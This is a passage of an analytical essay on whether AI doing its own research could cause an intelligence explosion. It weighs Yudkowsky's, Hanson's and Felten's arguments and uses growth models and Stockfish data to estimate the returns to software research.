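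Yudkowsky doesn't trust these numbers, since physical limits would intervene and chips might get harder to improve, but he does think faster researchers would make faster progress. As an extreme case, he imagines minds that think a million times as fast as ours. They could fit the roughly 2,400 years between Socrates and the computing pioneer Alan Turing into less than a day, and he thinks it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

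Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such a calculation assumes the generation time, his term for the time needed to go once round the feedback loop, quickly approaches zero. He shows that growth can't otherwise reach infinity in a finite time. If each round in Yudkowsky's example still doubled the speed of computers but no round could take less than a month, computers would become 32 times as fast in about 35 months. Their speed would then double every month, which is extremely fast but is ordinary exponential growth.

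Chess is a good example of how testing can keep the generation time long. Confirming a two-point improvement in Stockfish takes about 60,000 games. A programmer who thought a million times as fast as a person would still have to wait for those games. Many can run at once, but each still takes time.

Hanson was wary of Yudkowsky's whole approach. He argued that people invent new mechanisms and abstractions too easily, and that when they think about a distant future they should rely on ones that have already proved useful for more familiar problems. Nobody can directly measure how hard the next improvement will be, the way they can measure the speed of chips or the rating of a chess engine. Despite this caution about methods, Hanson extrapolated from earlier economic revolutions and suggested that the next one might bring a world economy that doubles every week to every month.

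The Lucas critique is a convincing reason not to extend the chess trend into a period when AI does the research. But it can't be used to estimate how much the trend would change, and Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague qualitative predictions.

### Felten's argument that nothing explodes

Felten used chess to argue for the opposite conclusion on the Princeton CITP blog in January 2018. Elo ratings had risen in a straight line for over 30 years, although computing power and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially. He asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that exponentially more intelligence made a machine only linearly better at designing other machines. If I is the machine's intelligence, then

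dI/dt = k log I

where k is a constant. Over a long time T, intelligence then grows roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Between T = 100 and T = 200, for example, T log T increases by a factor of 2.3, where a straight line from zero would double.

Yudkowsky had described much the same argument five years earlier, under the name "intelligence fizzle", as one of several possible positions. Felten, who had studied how much more computers can achieve with more resources, found it very plausible that designing machines is like chess, though he did not claim to know this. He thought that people who predict an explosion should have to explain why designing machines is different. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, similarly argues that the prediction rests on assumptions about growth that have too little support.

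In an earlier post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. The human population seems to be a counterexample. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size. That is faster than exponential growth, though it has not continued in recent decades.

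A more serious problem is that Felten's equation depends on the unit of output. He assumes that a given amount of design work adds a fixed number of units to a machine's intelligence, as programmers' work added Elo points to chess engines. But if we measure chess software by how much computing power it saves, it improved exponentially. Stockfish became 55% more efficient each year, and between 1995 and 2015 the computing power needed to win the 1995 championship fell fiftyfold. If design work improves a machine by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, the equation becomes

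dI/dt = k I log I

This keeps Felten's assumption of diminishing returns, because each doubling of intelligence still adds only a constant amount to a machine's design skill. The table shows the effect of the change, with k = 1 and intelligence starting at 2. The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth for comparison.

| Time | dI/dt = log I | dI/dt = I | dI/dt = I log I |
|---|---|---|---|
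| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 15 | 168 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 40 | 1.1 million |

Ord uses the equation in the last column to show that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In his general test, if dI/dt = f(I), the time needed to reach any level of I is the integral of 1/f(I) up to that level. I becomes infinite in a finite time only if the integral stays finite as the level goes to infinity. It does for Yudkowsky's equation, but not for log I or I log I. Felten was therefore right that diminishing returns of this kind rule out a literal singularity, but they don't rule out growth that would look like an explosion to anyone living through it.

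Computing power saved seems a better unit than Elo for measuring a feedback loop, because it determines how much research the next generation can do. If an AI researcher needs half as much computing power as before, the same computers can run twice as many. An extra 100 Elo points has no fixed effect on the amount of research. *Estimating Idea Production* also suggests choosing a measure that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does. Computing power saved can meet that condition, but a rating doesn't if it rises in a straight line while effort grows exponentially.

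Michael Morehouse, a reader of Felten's follow-up post on Princeton CITP, also raised copying, arguing that once a machine plays near-perfect chess, people can make as many equally good machines as they like. Felten replied that nobody was making them, because a huge supply of near-perfect chess players would make very little difference to human life. He was right about chess players, but a huge supply of machines that are good at AI research would be worth having.

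Still, percentage improvements also get harder to find. An equation in which they don't is as one-sided as Felten's.

### When does a feedback loop speed up?

Economists who study research often use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the efficiency of some software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R be the amount of research. Then

growth rate of S = θ · R^λ · S^(−β)

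where θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate one another's work it is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, so each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of efficiency.

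Now suppose the software does the research itself. On a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research, so R is proportional to S and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − β). If r is greater than 1, λ is greater than β and the growth rate rises as the software improves. The growth rate falls if r is less than 1 and stays constant if r is exactly 1, in which case the software improves exponentially.

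Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain this with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. Doubling their efficiency takes two papers, so a single AI needs two months, after which the same computers can run two AIs. The table shows two versions of what happens next.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Time taken | r |
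|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | 0.63 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | 1.7 |

Improvements get harder to find in both versions. In the upper row, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, but there are only twice as many AIs to write them. In the lower row, the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If nothing stopped the AIs, their efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

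Under this model, Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap. He claimed that if the difficulty of improving chips had risen fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have improved them exponentially. That would be true if the number of engineers had stayed the same, but exponentially growing research effort can produce exponential progress even when r is below 1. To predict what AI would do, we need to know whether the technology improved faster than the effort grew. Yudkowsky himself notes that this happened with chips, as computing power doubled faster than Intel's investment. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r between 5 and 7 for hardware, which they think may be somewhat too high.

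### What Stockfish implies about r

*Estimating Idea Production*, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, estimates r for Stockfish from the number of Fishtest tests and the computing power saved. The best fit has λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, which gives r = 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is a little more than one standard error above that estimate, and a rough 95% range is 0.53 to 1.12. Epoch AI's summary of the research, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, calls the result "some weak evidence against" a runaway loop.

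Progress would slow only gradually at a value slightly below 1. With Stockfish's exponents, the growth rate is proportional to S^(−0.084), so each doubling takes about 6% longer than the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days. The figures for r = 0.7 and r = 3 come from Eth and Davidson, who set λ to 1.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | Stockfish's exponents | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
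| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 | 32 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 34 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 36 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 38 | 4.8 |
| All five | 300 | about 170 | about 73 |

If the first doubling of software efficiency took 30 days, then with Stockfish's exponents software would become about a thousand times as efficient in 13 months. Most people would call that a fast takeoff, although progress would be slowing the whole time. The 30-day figure is an assumption about AI that has just taken over its own research, and chess provides no evidence for it. At Stockfish's actual pace, the first doubling takes about 19 months. The speed of progress when AI takes over the research may therefore matter as much as whether r is a little above or below 1.

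The estimate of r also depends heavily on the method. Simply dividing the growth of software by the growth of research, 55% by 23%, gives about 2.4, which puts chess well above the threshold. This is valid only if the software's growth had already settled at r times the growth of research. Fishtest expanded enormously just before the period and during its early part, so Stockfish may still have been benefiting years later. The fitted model allows for this and uses the ups and downs in testing as well as the overall trend, so its figure of 0.825 is more believable. Still, the roughly threefold difference between two estimates from the same data is a concern.

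The estimate of r also depends on how many Elo points a doubling of computing power is worth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho use about 99. If a doubling is worth less, the same gain in rating represents a larger gain in efficiency, and r rises in proportion. At 82 points per doubling, r would be 1, and at the 70 points that chess programmers commonly quote, it would be about 1.17. The figure of 99 is probably a better match for these data because both it and the ratings come from the Stockfish project, though no fixed figure can be right for every year from 2013 to 2024.

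Counting tests is a debatable way to measure research. A test uses volunteers' computers to check an idea someone has already had, so the estimate may reflect the returns to checking ideas more than the returns to having them. The survey notes that an alternative is to count the people working on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower count can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, which would give a lower r.

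Finally, the data begin when engines were already far better than people. Eth and Davidson point out that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that its hardware allows. Engines were getting closer to perfect play throughout the years covered, so r may have been higher earlier, when they were improving through the range of human skill. This is a guess, because nobody has daily records of research effort for that earlier period.

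### How much weight does the chess estimate deserve?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also estimated r for four other kinds of software. SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate limited resources. The ranges cover 90% of the probability, except that the one for chess is calculated from the estimate's standard error.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
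|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Chess has the lowest estimate and by far the narrowest range. The estimates for the other fields each rely on a single average rate of improvement and a count of people who published papers. Epoch AI therefore gives chess the most weight, but still considers it very plausible that r is above 1 for software in general.

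Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision and discount chess, partly because they say the chess algorithms don't depend on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. That is true of the earlier years, and people still write Stockfish's search by hand. But Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since 2020, and that change produced the most obvious jump in the data.

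In another respect, chess fits the model better than computer vision, because the chess data directly measure the computing power needed to run software. The threshold of 1 applies to this quantity, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can support. The figures for computer vision measure the computing power needed for training, and those for reinforcement learning measure how much experience a program needs. Eth and Davidson reply that the efficiency of training image recognition systems and the efficiency of running them improved at similar rates.

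Their best guess for r in AI research is about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. This range includes two allowances. They think r could double because AI systems become more capable as well as cheaper to run, and could double again because of techniques applied after the main training. Both allowances are plausible, but they are judgements, not measurements. If chess deserves even moderate weight, r could easily be close to 1, where a small error in any of these numbers would change the conclusion about whether progress speeds up.

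The model may also be too simple. Ord notes that it describes a "labour explosion", in which the same AI gets cheaper and more numerous but no smarter. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could make a runaway loop less likely. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that an explosion can happen only if AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder, and its baseline estimate is that they can. Chess engines are a discouraging example. Even a clever developer can't tell by thought alone whether a change is worth two rating points, so most of Stockfish's progress has needed enormous numbers of test games. Better ideas would reduce the number of failed tests, but the successful changes would still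 need testing.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that much of the measured progress in AI software comes from better data and from a few changes that help more as training gets larger. Those changes resemble the way chess programs adapted to bigger computers. If their effect is large, software would improve more slowly once the stock of computers stopped growing, and past progress would overstate what AI could achieve by itself. But Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier analyses of an explosion used overly conservative estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence, which seems fair.

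### The partial loops in computer chess

Chess engines have contributed to their own improvement in limited ways. A modern engine contains many numerical settings, such as how much effort to spend on an unpromising move. Fishtest can adjust these automatically by playing games between versions with slightly different values and moving towards the values that score better, so the engine's own games determine how it changes. But once the settings are close to their best values, further tuning gains little until a programmer adds something new to adjust.

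Engines have also produced training data for their successors. Stockfish's networks, for example, learned from positions scored by a search and later by Leela. A better network improves the search, which can then produce better scores for training the next network. But shogi programmers came up with the idea for this type of network, which no engine was capable of doing.

AlphaZero came closest to a complete self-improvement loop, because its network and its search improved each other without human help. But its gains shrank quickly. It passed Stockfish 8 with more than half of its training left, and in those remaining five hours it got only 50 to 100 points ahead.

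AlphaZero may have levelled off because it could change only the numbers inside its network. This seems likelier than that it had reached perfect play, since Stockfish has gained several hundred rating points since then. DeepMind's researchers had chosen the network's size and layout, the search method and the training procedure, and AlphaZero could not replace any of them. An AI that did AI research could, so AlphaZero is weak evidence about a system that can redesign itself. It does show that improvement within a fixed design can be extremely fast and then run out.

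QUEEN, the language model that improved through repeated rounds of search and training, had the same limit, because it could not change the design its developers started with.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe what all these loops lacked. It treats a feedback loop as a chain of links. The strength of each link is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%, and the strength of the whole loop is the product of its links' strengths. In AI research, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements to software. In chess, the first link was strong because better software made engines play much better. The second was close to zero because skill at chess doesn't help with writing chess programs. Stockfish can beat any person at chess but can't write any of its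 own code. Because the strengths are multiplied, one link near zero makes the whole loop weak even if the others are strong.

In this framework, progress sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of all the feedback loops add up to more than 1. One loop exists even when people do all the research, because existing ideas affect how easily they find new ones. Its strength is 1 − β, which is 0.52 with Stockfish's exponents. If Stockfish had been able to do all the research itself, a second loop would have added λ, or 0.39, for a total of 0.92. On the best estimate, then, its progress would have fallen just short of sustaining its own acceleration.

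The main difference between general AI systems and chess engines is that general systems write code and run experiments, so improving them can directly improve the research that produces the next system. Chess engines had no such link, so we can't use the chess record to estimate how strong it will be.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research now provides direct but mixed evidence. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this calculation rough, and because the figure has been rising, they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They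 also cite surveys and benchmarks suggesting that AI systems are becoming more useful for finding better algorithms. But algorithms have so far improved while computing power was growing quickly, and shortages of electricity or money could slow that growth. AI could also do a growing share of the research without speeding up progress if improvements get harder to find at the same time.
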